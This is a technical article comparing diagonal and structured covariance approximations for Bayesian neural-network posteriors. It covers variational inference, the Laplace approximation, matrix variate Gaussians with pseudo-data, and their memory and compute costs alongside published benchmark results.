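# Structured-covariance approximations for neural-network posteriors and their cost against diagonal ones

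## Gaussian posteriors over weights and what a diagonal covariance omits

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each. Many settings of the weights fit a training set about equally well but give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Averaging over those settings lets the network express uncertainty where a single trained network is often overconfident. The exact distribution cannot feasibly be computed for networks of useful size, so many practical methods approximate it with a Gaussian. A Gaussian over $d$ weights has a mean for each weight and a $d \times d$ covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of weights in its other entries.

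With millions of weights, the full covariance matrix is far too large to work with. The *diagonal* or *mean-field* approximation, which needs the least memory and computing time, keeps only the diagonal and treats the weights as independent. *Structured* covariances keep some of the correlations in a compact form, but need more memory and time than a diagonal. Researchers have argued since 1992 about whether the correlations are worth these extra resources.

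### The posterior and two ways to approximate it

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data. A prior $p(w)$ describes the weights before any data, often as a Gaussian around zero, and the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well a given setting of the weights explains the data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data and the prior:

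$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The integral runs over every possible setting of the weights and is intractable for a large network. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways to avoid computing it, of which variational inference and the Laplace approximation are relevant here. Both produce a tractable distribution $q(w)$ that approximates the posterior.

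Prediction then works by averaging. One draws $S$ sets of weights from $q$, runs the network once with each set, and averages the probabilities that come out:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_s), \qquad w_s \sim q(w).$$

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) point out in *Liberty or Depth* that most uses of a Bayesian network depend only on this average, and that the distribution over weights has no value in itself. Modelling off-diagonal covariance is therefore worth the extra computation only if it changes the predictions.

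**Variational inference** (VI) picks a family of distributions, such as Gaussians with diagonal covariance, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w)]$, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. The KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior contains the unknown $p(D)$, but $p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

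$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)).$$

The first term is the fit to the data, averaged over the noise in the weights. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. When $q$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the prior has mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the penalty has a closed form:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0^{-1}\Sigma) + (\mu-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(\mu-\mu_0) - d + \log\frac{\det \Sigma_0}{\det \Sigma}\Big].$$

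The fit term usually has no closed form, so training estimates it from samples $w = \mu + L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $LL^\top = \Sigma$. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, $L$ is a diagonal matrix of standard deviations, a sample takes one multiplication per weight, and the determinant of $\Sigma$ is a product of $d$ numbers. For a general $\Sigma$, $L$ is a large triangular matrix, and each sample requires multiplying by it.

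**The Laplace approximation** starts from a network that someone has already trained. Let $\hat{w}$ be the trained weights, at a maximum of the posterior. Near that point,

$$\log p(w \mid D) \approx \log p(\hat{w} \mid D) - \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat{w})^\top A\,(w-\hat{w}), \qquad A = -\nabla^2 \log p(w \mid D)\big|_{w=\hat{w}},$$

and the right-hand side is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $A^{-1}$, up to a constant. The matrix $A$ is the curvature of the regularised training loss. It is also the Gaussian's *precision matrix*, meaning the inverse of its covariance. Steep directions of the loss get little variance and flat directions get a lot. Schnaus, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, describe the exact curvature matrix as computationally intractable for modern architectures,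 so in practice something has to stand in for $A$ too. The diagonal version keeps only the entries $A_{ii}$ and gives weight $i$ the variance $1/A_{ii}$.

Accuracy is a poor yardstick for any of this because it ignores how confident the network was. Experiments therefore lean on two other scores, both better when lower. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

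$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n).$$

A test case where the correct label got probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one where it got 0.01 adds 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the score. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the $N$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares the two averages within each bin:

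$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a model claims 90% confidence on a group of images and gets 80% of them right, that group's calibration gap is 0.1. A low ECE alone is easy to achieve, because a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies is useless but almost perfectly calibrated. NLL penalizes that classifier, which is a reason to read the two metrics together.

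### Two weights with correlation 0.9

Two weights are enough to show what goes missing. Suppose the posterior is exactly Gaussian, each weight has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 & -4.74 \\ -4.74 & 5.26 \end{pmatrix}.$$

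Mean-field VI looks for the diagonal covariance $\Psi$ that minimises the KL divergence. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, give a short derivation of the answer. Once the means agree, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{tr}(\Psi\Sigma^{-1}) - \log\det(\Psi\Sigma^{-1}) - d\,\big],$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $\Psi_{ii}$ to zero gives $\Psi_{ii} = 1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}$. Here that is $1/5.26 = 0.19$. The number has a plain meaning: it is the variance that one weight would still have if somebody revealed the exact value of the other. Mean-field VI uses this conditional variance as though it were the whole uncertainty about the weight. Margossian and Saul prove that for a Gaussian posterior the result never exceeds the true variance, and that it falls short for at least one weight whenever there is any correlation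 at all.

A diagonal Laplace approximation also gives a variance of 0.19. It keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which for a Gaussian posterior is $\Sigma^{-1}$, and inverts it. *LR-GLM* (2019), a paper on Bayesian regression with many variables, works out the general two-weight case. If the weights have variances $a$ and $c$ and covariance $b$, the approximation gives the first weight a variance of $a - b^2/c$, which here is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$.

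Another way to make the covariance diagonal is to delete the off-diagonal entries of the true $\Sigma$, which leaves each weight with its correct variance of 1. A method does this when it estimates each weight's variance from many samples and ignores the covariances. Minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, gives the same result, as Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) note in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*.

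To see what each choice does to predictions, take a network with no hidden layer and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The output is the sum of the weights for the input $(1, 1)$ and their difference for $(1, -1)$. The true variance of the sum is $1 + 1 + 2(0.9) = 3.8$, and the true variance of the difference is $1 + 1 - 2(0.9) = 0.2$.

| | True posterior | Mean-field VI or diagonal Laplace | Diagonal of the true covariance |
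|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Variance of the sum | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Determinant of the covariance | 0.19 | 0.036 | 1 |

Of the two diagonal approximations, mean-field VI underestimates the uncertainty in the sum by a factor of ten, and deleting the covariances overestimates the uncertainty in the difference by the same factor. Each method gets the uncertainty in the other quantity right to within a factor of two.

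The two errors should also affect predictions on different inputs. Under a prior that treats the two weights alike and independently, a posterior is narrow in the directions that the training data have determined. In this example that direction is the difference between the weights, so the training inputs must mostly have resembled $(1, -1)$. Deleting the covariances adds a lot of noise to predictions on these familiar inputs, so the NLL on an ordinary test set should get worse. The mean-field solution does little harm on these inputs but is overconfident on inputs like $(1, 1)$, which the training data hardly covered and an ordinary test set may rarely contain. A comparison between a structured covariance and "the diagonal" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the diagonal variances were obtained.

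No choice of variances fixes the problem, because the sum and difference of two independent weights always have equal variance, and here the true values differ by a factor of 19. Margossian and colleagues prove more generally that, for any distribution with correlated components, a diagonal approximation can match the variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance (a measure of overall spread), but only one of the three. In the example, matching the determinant would require a variance of about 0.44 per weight, which gives a variance of 0.87 for both the sum and the difference.

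With more weights, the shrinkage can get worse while the objective looks better. Margossian and Saul study $n$ variables that all have the same correlation with each other. At correlation 0.9 and large $n$, mean-field VI shrinks every variance to a tenth of its true value, yet the KL divergence per variable goes to zero as $n$ grows. An ELBO per weight very close to the best possible is therefore only weak evidence that the variances are accurate.

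The analysis so far assumes a Gaussian posterior, which a neural network does not have. Margossian and Saul found that mean-field VI still underestimated variances on average, though not for every variable, on several non-Gaussian models from Bayesian statistics. A more important difference for networks is that their loss surfaces have many good regions with different curvature, so VI can settle in one where independent noise raises the loss only slightly. In the two-weight example, the curvature is the same everywhere, so a mean-field approximation cannot improve by moving.

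### The argument before 2016

David MacKay, who developed the Laplace approximation for neural networks, rejected diagonal covariances in 1992. Farquhar and colleagues quote him as calling such an approximation "no good" because the weights are too strongly correlated in the posterior. MacKay's method trained a network in the usual way to find a local optimum, then built a Gaussian with full covariance around it.

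A year later, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp treated the weights as independent, each with its own mean and variance. They framed training as data compression, where a sender must transmit the weights and the remaining prediction errors to a receiver in as few bits as possible, and showed that noisy weights take few bits to send. The number of bits needed for a weight is the KL divergence between its distribution and the prior, so in modern terms they were training with the ELBO.

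They conceded that it was unclear how much was lost by omitting the covariances. They also knew from MacKay that the covariances are significant when one trains by ordinary backpropagation and fits the Gaussian afterwards. They argued that training the distribution directly is different because their cost function penalizes correlated noise in the weights too heavily, so learning should move towards solutions where the noise is close to independent. This is compatible with MacKay's objection, which concerned a Gaussian fitted at a point that training had chosen without regard to covariance.

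In 1993, Hinton and van Camp trained a network with 521 noisy weights to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each, using 105 training cases. Of five runs from random starts, the one with the best training objective had a squared error of 0.286 relative to always guessing the mean. Ordinary weight decay gave 0.317, and the same network without noise or penalty gave 0.967. None of these baselines had a covariance with off-diagonal terms, so the result supports noisy weights in general but doesn't show how much is lost by treating the weights as independent. Hinton and van Camp were still running simulations to find out whether the covariances actually shrank.

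In the same experiments, the network collapsed when Hinton and van Camp applied the full penalty on the weights from the start. All the weights except the output bias became equal, and the output was simply the mean. They avoided this by multiplying the penalty by 0.05 at first and raising the factor to 1 in stages. Yet the collapsed solution had the best objective value they found, despite a relative error of about 1. They called this a serious embarrassment, either for the description-length principle or for their way of describing the weights.

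Barber and Bishop, in *Ensemble Learning for Multi-Layer Networks* (1998), removed the restriction to independent weights. For a network with one hidden layer and a suitable activation function, they reduced the difficult part of the KL divergence to a one-dimensional numerical integral, which made VI with a full covariance possible. On a toy regression problem with two parameters they measured the KL divergence of three fits:

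- Laplace approximation: 41
- VI with a diagonal covariance: 4.6
- VI with a full covariance: 3.9

Most of the improvement came from fitting the Gaussian to the whole posterior, whereas Laplace's method uses the curvature at a single point. Adding the correlation helped much less. This is only one toy posterior, but it suggests caution when comparing a structured Laplace approximation with a diagonal variational one, because the two differ in both fitting method and covariance structure.

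A full covariance over $k$ weights has $k(k+1)/2$ free entries, and Barber and Bishop considered that growth a problem even in 1998. They also implemented a cheaper form,

$$C = \mathrm{diag}(d_1^2, \dots, d_k^2) + \sum_{i=1}^{s} s_i s_i^\top,$$

with an independent variance for each weight plus $s$ directions along which the weights vary together. It takes $k(s+1)$ numbers. Their one standard benchmark, Boston house prices with 128 training and 378 test examples, used this form with $s = 1$. The mean squared test error was 0.22, against 0.28 for the diagonal version and 0.33 for the Laplace approximation. A single correlated direction was thus worth about as much as the step from Laplace to diagonal VI. The network had four hidden units and some 60 weights, and the comparison came without error bars, so it says little about large networks.

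These early methods relied on exact or nearly exact integrals for networks with one hidden layer. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) introduced a stochastic method that works for most architectures, and Farquhar and colleagues list it among the mean-field methods. Farquhar and colleagues are closer to Hinton and van Camp's position than to MacKay's, and they also claim that the mean-field restriction matters less in deeper networks.

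### What a full covariance costs on two real layers

The comparisons below use two layers of ordinary size. The first is a dense layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, which has 1,048,576 weights. The second is a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters, 512 input channels and 512 output channels, a shape common in large image classifiers. It has $3 \times 3 \times 512 \times 512 = 2{,}359{,}296$ weights. The counts leave out biases, and the storage figures assume 32-bit numbers.

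| | Dense, 1,024 × 1,024 | Convolution, 3 × 3, 512 to 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,048,576 | 2,359,296 |
| Diagonal covariance, entries | 1,048,576 | 2,359,296 |
| Diagonal covariance, storage | 4.2 MB | 9.4 MB |
| Full covariance, entries | 1.10 trillion | 5.57 trillion |
| Full covariance, storage | 4.4 TB | 22.3 TB |

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so an implementation can store only about half of these entries, which is 0.55 trillion for the dense layer and 2.8 trillion for the convolution. These still take 2.2 and 11.1 terabytes, each for one layer of a network that may have dozens, and they exclude covariances between layers. A diagonal Gaussian stores a mean and a variance for each weight, so it needs only twice the storage of the ordinary network.

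A full covariance also requires far more computation than a diagonal one. Drawing one sample of the dense layer's weights takes about 0.55 trillion multiplications with a full covariance. With a diagonal one it takes about a million, roughly what the layer needs to process one input. A full Laplace approximation would also have to invert or factorise the curvature matrix, which takes work that grows with the cube of the number of weights and is on the order of $10^{18}$ operations for the dense layer.

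Barber and Bishop's more compact form scales far better. Each correlated direction adds 1,048,576 numbers, another 4.2 MB, to the dense layer's covariance. However, this form treats the weights as one long list and ignores their grid structure, in which weights in the same row or column share an input or an output unit.

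## Matrix variate Gaussian posteriors

A *matrix variate Gaussian* (MVG) describes the covariance of a layer's weights compactly, using one small matrix for the rows (input units) and another for the columns (output units). Louizos and Welling (2016), in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors*, used it as the approximate posterior of a network trained with VI. The general MVG keeps correlations between weights, but their experiments used two diagonal matrices to reduce computation, and this version on its own keeps none.

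### The density and its covariance

Let $W$ be a weight matrix with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. An MVG has a mean matrix $M$ of the same shape, an $n \times n$ row covariance $U$ and a $p \times p$ column covariance $V$. Its density is

$$p(W) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big[V^{-1}(W-M)^\top U^{-1}(W-M)\big]\big)}{(2\pi)^{np/2}\,|V|^{n/2}\,|U|^{p/2}},$$

where the bars denote determinants. The exponents cross over because $U$ applies once to each of the $p$ columns, and $V$ once to each of the $n$ rows. Louizos and Welling's printed formula has $n/2$ on both determinants, which is right only for a square matrix. Sun, Chen and Carin (2017), in *Learning Structured Weight Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the general form.

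Stacking the columns of $W$ into one long vector turns the MVG into an ordinary Gaussian with covariance $V \otimes U$. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of $V$ by the whole of $U$. For individual weights this means

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_{ij}, w_{kl}) = U_{ik}V_{jl}.$$

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that every variance is 1, the correlation in $U$ is 0.8 and the correlation in $V$ is 0.5. With the weights in the order $w_{11}, w_{21}, w_{12}, w_{22}$,

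$$V \otimes U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \otimes \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If two weights into the same output unit have correlation 0.8 and two weights out of the same input unit have correlation 0.5, then under a matrix variate Gaussian (MVG), weights that share neither unit, such as $w_{11}$ and $w_{22}$, must have correlation $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. An unrestricted covariance over four weights has ten free entries. The MVG has five, with three in each of the factors $U$ and $V$, less one because doubling $U$ and halving $V$ leaves their product unchanged. However, every output unit must have the same pattern of correlations among its incoming weights, so an MVG cannot give the first unit's weights a correlation of 0.8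 and the second unit's weights a correlation of −0.3.

To draw a sample, one fills an $n \times p$ matrix $E$ with independent standard Gaussian noise and computes

$$W = M + U^{1/2} E\, V^{1/2}.$$

Multiplying by $U^{1/2}$ on the left mixes the noise within each column, and multiplying by $V^{1/2}$ on the right mixes it within each row.

The KL term of the ELBO also avoids the large matrix. The trace of $V \otimes U$ is $\mathrm{tr}(V)\,\mathrm{tr}(U)$ and its determinant is $|V|^n|U|^p$. Putting these into the general formula for two Gaussians gives, for a prior with mean $M_0$ and covariances $U_0$ and $V_0$,

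$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(U_0^{-1}U)\,\mathrm{tr}(V_0^{-1}V) + \mathrm{tr}\big((M-M_0)^\top U_0^{-1}(M-M_0)V_0^{-1}\big) - np + p\log\tfrac{|U_0|}{|U|} + n\log\tfrac{|V_0|}{|V|}\Big].$$

Louizos and Welling find $M$, $U$ and $V$ by maximising the ELBO, whereas Kronecker-factored Laplace approximations compute the two factors from the curvature of a trained network.

### Diagonal factors leave the weights independent

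Louizos and Welling considered full row and column covariances too expensive in memory and computation, so they made both diagonal. Write $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for the diagonal of $U$ and $v_1, \dots, v_p$ for the diagonal of $V$. Then $U_{ik}$ is zero unless $i = k$, and $V_{jl}$ is zero unless $j = l$. The covariance between any two different weights is therefore zero, and all that remains is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_{ij}) = u_i v_j.$$

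In the small example, row terms 1 and 4 and column terms 1 and 9 give the four variances 1, 4, 9 and 36, and all other covariance entries are zero. This is a mean-field Gaussian with fewer free variances than usual. A layer needs $np + n + p$ parameters instead of $2np$, or 1,050,624 instead of 2,097,152 for the 1,024 by 1,024 dense layer.

Louizos and Welling expect easier training because there are fewer parameters to estimate and because the weights share information "due to the induced correlations". The first reason is right, but the second is wrong if it refers to the weights under this distribution. Although two weights in the same row share the parameter $u_i$, each has its own noise in $E$, so the weights are independent.

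Correlation requires a shared random variable, which *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) introduces by writing the weight matrix as $W = AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are random matrices with $r$ columns each. Weights in the same row of $W$ depend on the same random row of $A$, so they can covary, and the number of variational parameters grows only as $r(n+p)$. However, every sampled weight matrix has rank at most $r$, whereas a mean-field Gaussian has support on all matrices.

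The 2016 model also correlates a layer's outputs for different inputs, even when $U$ is diagonal, because the outputs $AW$ for a batch of inputs $A$ follow an MVG with row covariance $AUA^\top$. Louizos and Welling use this to connect their network to Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. But outputs correlate in this way under ordinary mean-field posteriors too, because all the inputs pass through the same random weights. The product form $u_i v_j$ also gives every output unit the same covariance across inputs, up to the factor $v_j$, which lets the model use its other component, pseudo-data, with little computation.

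### What the pseudo-data add

Each layer in the 2016 model has $m$ pairs of *pseudo-data*. A pair consists of an invented input to the layer and an invented output, and training adjusts both along with the other parameters. Let $\tilde A$ be the $m \times n$ matrix of pseudo-inputs and $\tilde B$ the $m \times p$ matrix of pseudo-outputs. The model samples the layer's output as though someone had already observed that the weights map $\tilde A$ to $\tilde B$. For a real input $a$, written as a row, the output is Gaussian with

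$$\text{mean } \; aM + s^\top K^{-1}(\tilde B - \tilde A M), \qquad \text{covariance } \; (aUa^\top - s^\top K^{-1}s)\,V,$$

where $K = \tilde A U \tilde A^\top$ and $s = \tilde A U a^\top$. An input close to a pseudo-input gets an output close to the matching pseudo-output, with little variance. If an input has nothing in common with any pseudo-input, $s$ is zero and the pseudo-data have no effect.

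The formula for the covariance implies that pseudo-data do introduce correlations between weights. The term in brackets equals $aU'a^\top$, with a new row covariance

$$U' = U - U\tilde A^\top K^{-1}\tilde A U,$$

and $U'$ generally has off-diagonal entries even when $U$ has none. Suppose a unit has two incoming weights, $U$ is the identity matrix, and the only pseudo-input is $(1, -1)$. Then

$$U' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

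With $v_j = 1$, the output variance is now 2 for the input $(1, 1)$ and 0 for $(1, -1)$. A single pseudo-input can thus fix the difference between two weights while leaving their sum uncertain, which no diagonal covariance can do. The effect is less extreme in the real model because Louizos and Welling also put noise on the pseudo-inputs and pseudo-outputs.

The product form of the variances keeps the computation manageable because the factor $v_j$ cancels out of the mean, so all the output units can use the same $m \times m$ matrix $K$. If each weight had its own variance, each output unit would need a separate matrix.

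The number of pairs must be smaller than the number of inputs to the layer, $n$, because $n$ independent pseudo-inputs would fix every weight exactly. Each layer also has its own pseudo-data, so the model includes no correlations between weights in different layers.

### Time and memory

For a square layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, computing the mean output $aM$ takes $n^2$ multiplications per data point. A mean-field layer needs about $n^2$ more for the output variances, while computing $aUa^\top$ with diagonal factors takes only about $n$. Inverting $K$ for the pseudo-data takes on the order of $m^3$ operations. Louizos and Welling therefore give a complexity of $O(n^2 + m^3)$ per data point and argue that the second term matters little because $m$ is usually much smaller than $n$.

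That condition is too weak, since $m^3$ exceeds $n^2$ above about 100 pairs in a layer 1,024 units wide. Their largest experiments allowed 150 pairs in layers of at most 750 units, where $m^3$ is 3.4 million and $n^2$ is 0.56 million. The problem is smaller in practice because $K$ does not depend on the real input. A batch of 100 data points that shares one draw of the pseudo-inputs needs only one inversion, which works out to about 34,000 operations per data point.

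Full factors require more computation. Drawing a whole weight matrix requires computing $U^{1/2}E$ and then $(U^{1/2}E)V^{1/2}$, which takes $n^2p + np^2$ multiplications, or half that with triangular roots. The table gives the requirements for the two example layers. It treats the convolution as a matrix with $3 \times 3 \times 512 = 4{,}608$ rows and 512 columns, and excludes the means, which every method stores.

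| | Dense, 1,024 × 1,024 | Convolution, 4,608 × 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field: variances | 1,048,576 (4.2 MB) | 2,359,296 (9.4 MB) |
| MVG, diagonal factors: entries | 2,048 (8 kB) | 5,120 (20 kB) |
| MVG, full factors: distinct entries | 1,049,600 (4.2 MB) | 10,750,464 (43 MB) |
| Mean-field: multiplications per weight sample | 1.0 million | 2.4 million |
| MVG, full factors: multiplications per weight sample | 1.1 billion | 6.0 billion |

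For the dense layer, two full factors take no more memory than the mean-field variances. For the convolution, they take 4.6 times as much because the row factor covers all 4,608 positions in an image patch, but their 43 megabytes is still far less than the terabytes an unrestricted covariance would need. Adding 100 pseudo-data pairs to the dense layer would require another 204,800 numbers, plus parameters for their noise.

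Time is the bigger obstacle, though a dense layer can avoid the cubic products. If training adjusts triangular roots of $U$ and $V$ directly, one can sample the layer's output for each data point instead of the weights. This takes about $n^2/2$ multiplications to compute $aUa^\top$ and $p^2/2$ to correlate the outputs, so a square layer needs roughly twice as many multiplications as in an ordinary forward pass. *The k-tied Normal Distribution* (Swiatkowski, Roth and colleagues, 2020) points out that this sampling method is not valid for convolutional layers.

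### The 2016 experiments

Louizos and Welling first tested the model on ten regression data sets from the UCI repository. They trained on 90% of each data set and tested on the rest, repeating this 20 times for most data sets. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest data sets, and usually ten pseudo-data pairs per layer.

The 2016 paper compared its model with three other methods, using published results. The 2011 stochastic VI method and probabilistic backpropagation are both mean-field. Probabilistic backpropagation fits independent Gaussians by passing means and variances through the network. The third method, dropout, switches units off at random and does not fit a Gaussian. The table compares the 2016 model with probabilistic backpropagation, the stronger of the two mean-field baselines, on five of the ten problems. Log-likelihood is the negative of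 the NLL, so higher is better.

| Data set | Error (RMSE), probabilistic backpropagation | Error (RMSE), 2016 model | Log-likelihood, probabilistic backpropagation | Log-likelihood, 2016 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.80 | 0.54 | −2.04 | −1.06 |
| Yacht | 1.02 | 0.71 | −1.63 | −1.30 |
| Boston | 3.01 | 2.70 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Power plant | 4.12 | 4.04 | −2.84 | −2.82 |
| Naval | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.73 | 2.46 |

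The 2016 model had the lower error on all ten problems and the better log-likelihood on nine. Its margin over dropout was smaller, as its log-likelihood was better on five problems, tied on one and worse on four.

On Naval, the model was accurate but badly underconfident, with the smallest error and the worst log-likelihood of the four methods. If its predictions were Gaussians of roughly constant width, a log-likelihood of 2.46 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.034, yet its typical error rounds to 0.00 and so was below 0.005.

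The second test was MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using dense networks that ignore the spatial arrangement of the pixels. Variational dropout, which Louizos and Welling classify as another method with a fully factorised posterior, served as a baseline at the same network sizes:

| Hidden layers | Variational dropout, test error | 2016 model, test error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 150 | about 1.42% | 1.18% |
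| 3 × 250 | about 1.28% | 1.11% |
| 3 × 500 | about 1.18% | 1.08% |
| 3 × 750 | about 1.09% | 1.05% |

Bayes by Backprop, also mean-field, had an error of 1.36% with two layers of 400 units, compared with 1.15% for the 2016 model. The gap to variational dropout shrinks from 24 of the 10,000 test images in the smallest network to four in the largest, which is well within sampling error. The comparison covers only accuracy, not the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

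Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of the covariance, because Louizos and Welling reported the MVG only with pseudo-data and the mean-field baselines only without them. They suggest that their model does better in small networks because the pseudo-data make up for the limited number of units. In a toy regression with 20 data points, their model fit well and the mean-field network underfit badly, but again only their model had pseudo-data.

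Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors*, cite these results as evidence that a matrix Gaussian with diagonal factors can significantly improve on a fully factorised posterior. The experiments cannot support that claim, because the diagonal-factor MVG was never tested on its own.

### How many variances a layer needs

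Swiatkowski and colleagues come close to providing the missing comparison. They arranged the standard deviations of a trained mean-field layer in a matrix of the same shape as the weights and found that a matrix of very low rank approximates it well. They then defined the *k-tied Normal*, a mean-field Gaussian whose matrix of standard deviations is the product of an $n \times k$ and a $k \times p$ matrix. It has $k(n+p)$ variance parameters. For the dense example layer at $k = 2$, that is 4,096, compared with over a million for ordinary mean-field.

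Swiatkowski and colleagues show that $k = 1$ is exactly the MVG with diagonal factors, since $u_i v_j$ is a rank-one pattern. They also prove that no MVG can represent a rank-two pattern of variances. Each variance in an MVG is a row term times a column term, so in the two-by-two case $\mathrm{Var}(w_{11})\,\mathrm{Var}(w_{22})$ must equal $\mathrm{Var}(w_{12})\,\mathrm{Var}(w_{21})$. Most sets of four variances don't satisfy this.

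They tested the idea in two ways. One was to train an ordinary mean-field network and then replace its standard deviations with a low-rank approximation. The other was to train with the tied form from the start. The table gives the test NLL.

| | Mean-field | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximated after training: MNIST, dense network | 0.100 | 0.677 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Approximated after training: CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.495 | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.501 |
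| Tied during training: MNIST, dense network | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.129 | 0.120 |
| Tied during training: CIFAR-100, small convolutional network | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| Tied during training: IMDB reviews, recurrent network | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.484 | 0.491 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ResNet-18 is a standard 18-layer convolutional network. Its ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.164 with the rank-one approximation, but only to 0.054 with rank two. So most of the million variances in a large layer are redundant, but one number per row and one per column is often slightly too few.

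When the networks trained with tied variances from the start, $k = 1$ did worse than mean-field on two of the three problems and slightly better on the third. These experiments used different networks from those of 2016 and shared only the MNIST data set, with a different setup. Still, the rank-one variances seem unlikely to have produced the 2016 improvements, so the pseudo-data are the more plausible cause.

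These experiments give more support to Louizos and Welling's other argument, that fewer variance parameters are easier to estimate. Early in training on MNIST, the gradients for the tied parameters had a far higher signal-to-noise ratio than those for mean-field (5,840 against 4 for one layer at step 1,000). By step 9,000, the negative ELBO was 2.1 with $k = 1$ and 15.4 with mean-field, though after about 300 epochs mean-field's was slightly lower. Sharing variances thus sped up training even though the approximation had no correlations between the weights. In a small timing test, a step took 6.1 milliseconds with $k = 2$ and 7.2 with mean-field.

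### Restoring the off-diagonal entries

An MVG can keep some correlations without two full covariance factors. Sun and colleagues write the weight matrix as a product of three matrices, with a rotation on each side and independent entries in the middle one. Each rotation is a single reflection, so it needs only one vector of parameters. Reflecting a diagonal matrix changes it by a matrix of rank at most two, so this adds only a few directions of correlation. *Learning Structural Weight Uncertainty for Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) generalises this to $K$ reflections per side, with $(K+1)(n+p) + np$ parameters in total. Even with ten reflections per side, the dense example layer needs only about 22,500 parameters beyond its means.

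Sun and colleagues reran the 2016 paper's code on the same ten UCI problems, with two hidden layers, and compared it with their own method. Their method had a better log-likelihood on seven problems, a worse one on two, and tied on one. Its largest gain was on Naval, where it scored 4.85 against 2.47. It also ran 1.5 to 14 times faster on a CPU, even though its sampling time grows with the cube of the layer width. But their method builds on probabilistic backpropagation rather than VI, and they did not rerun the mean-field version on these problems, so it is unknown how much the correlations contributed.

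The rerun also shows how sensitive such benchmarks are to the setup. On Boston, the 2016 model now had an error of 3.18 and a log-likelihood of −2.71. Both are worse than the 3.01 and −2.57 that Louizos and Welling had listed for probabilistic backpropagation.

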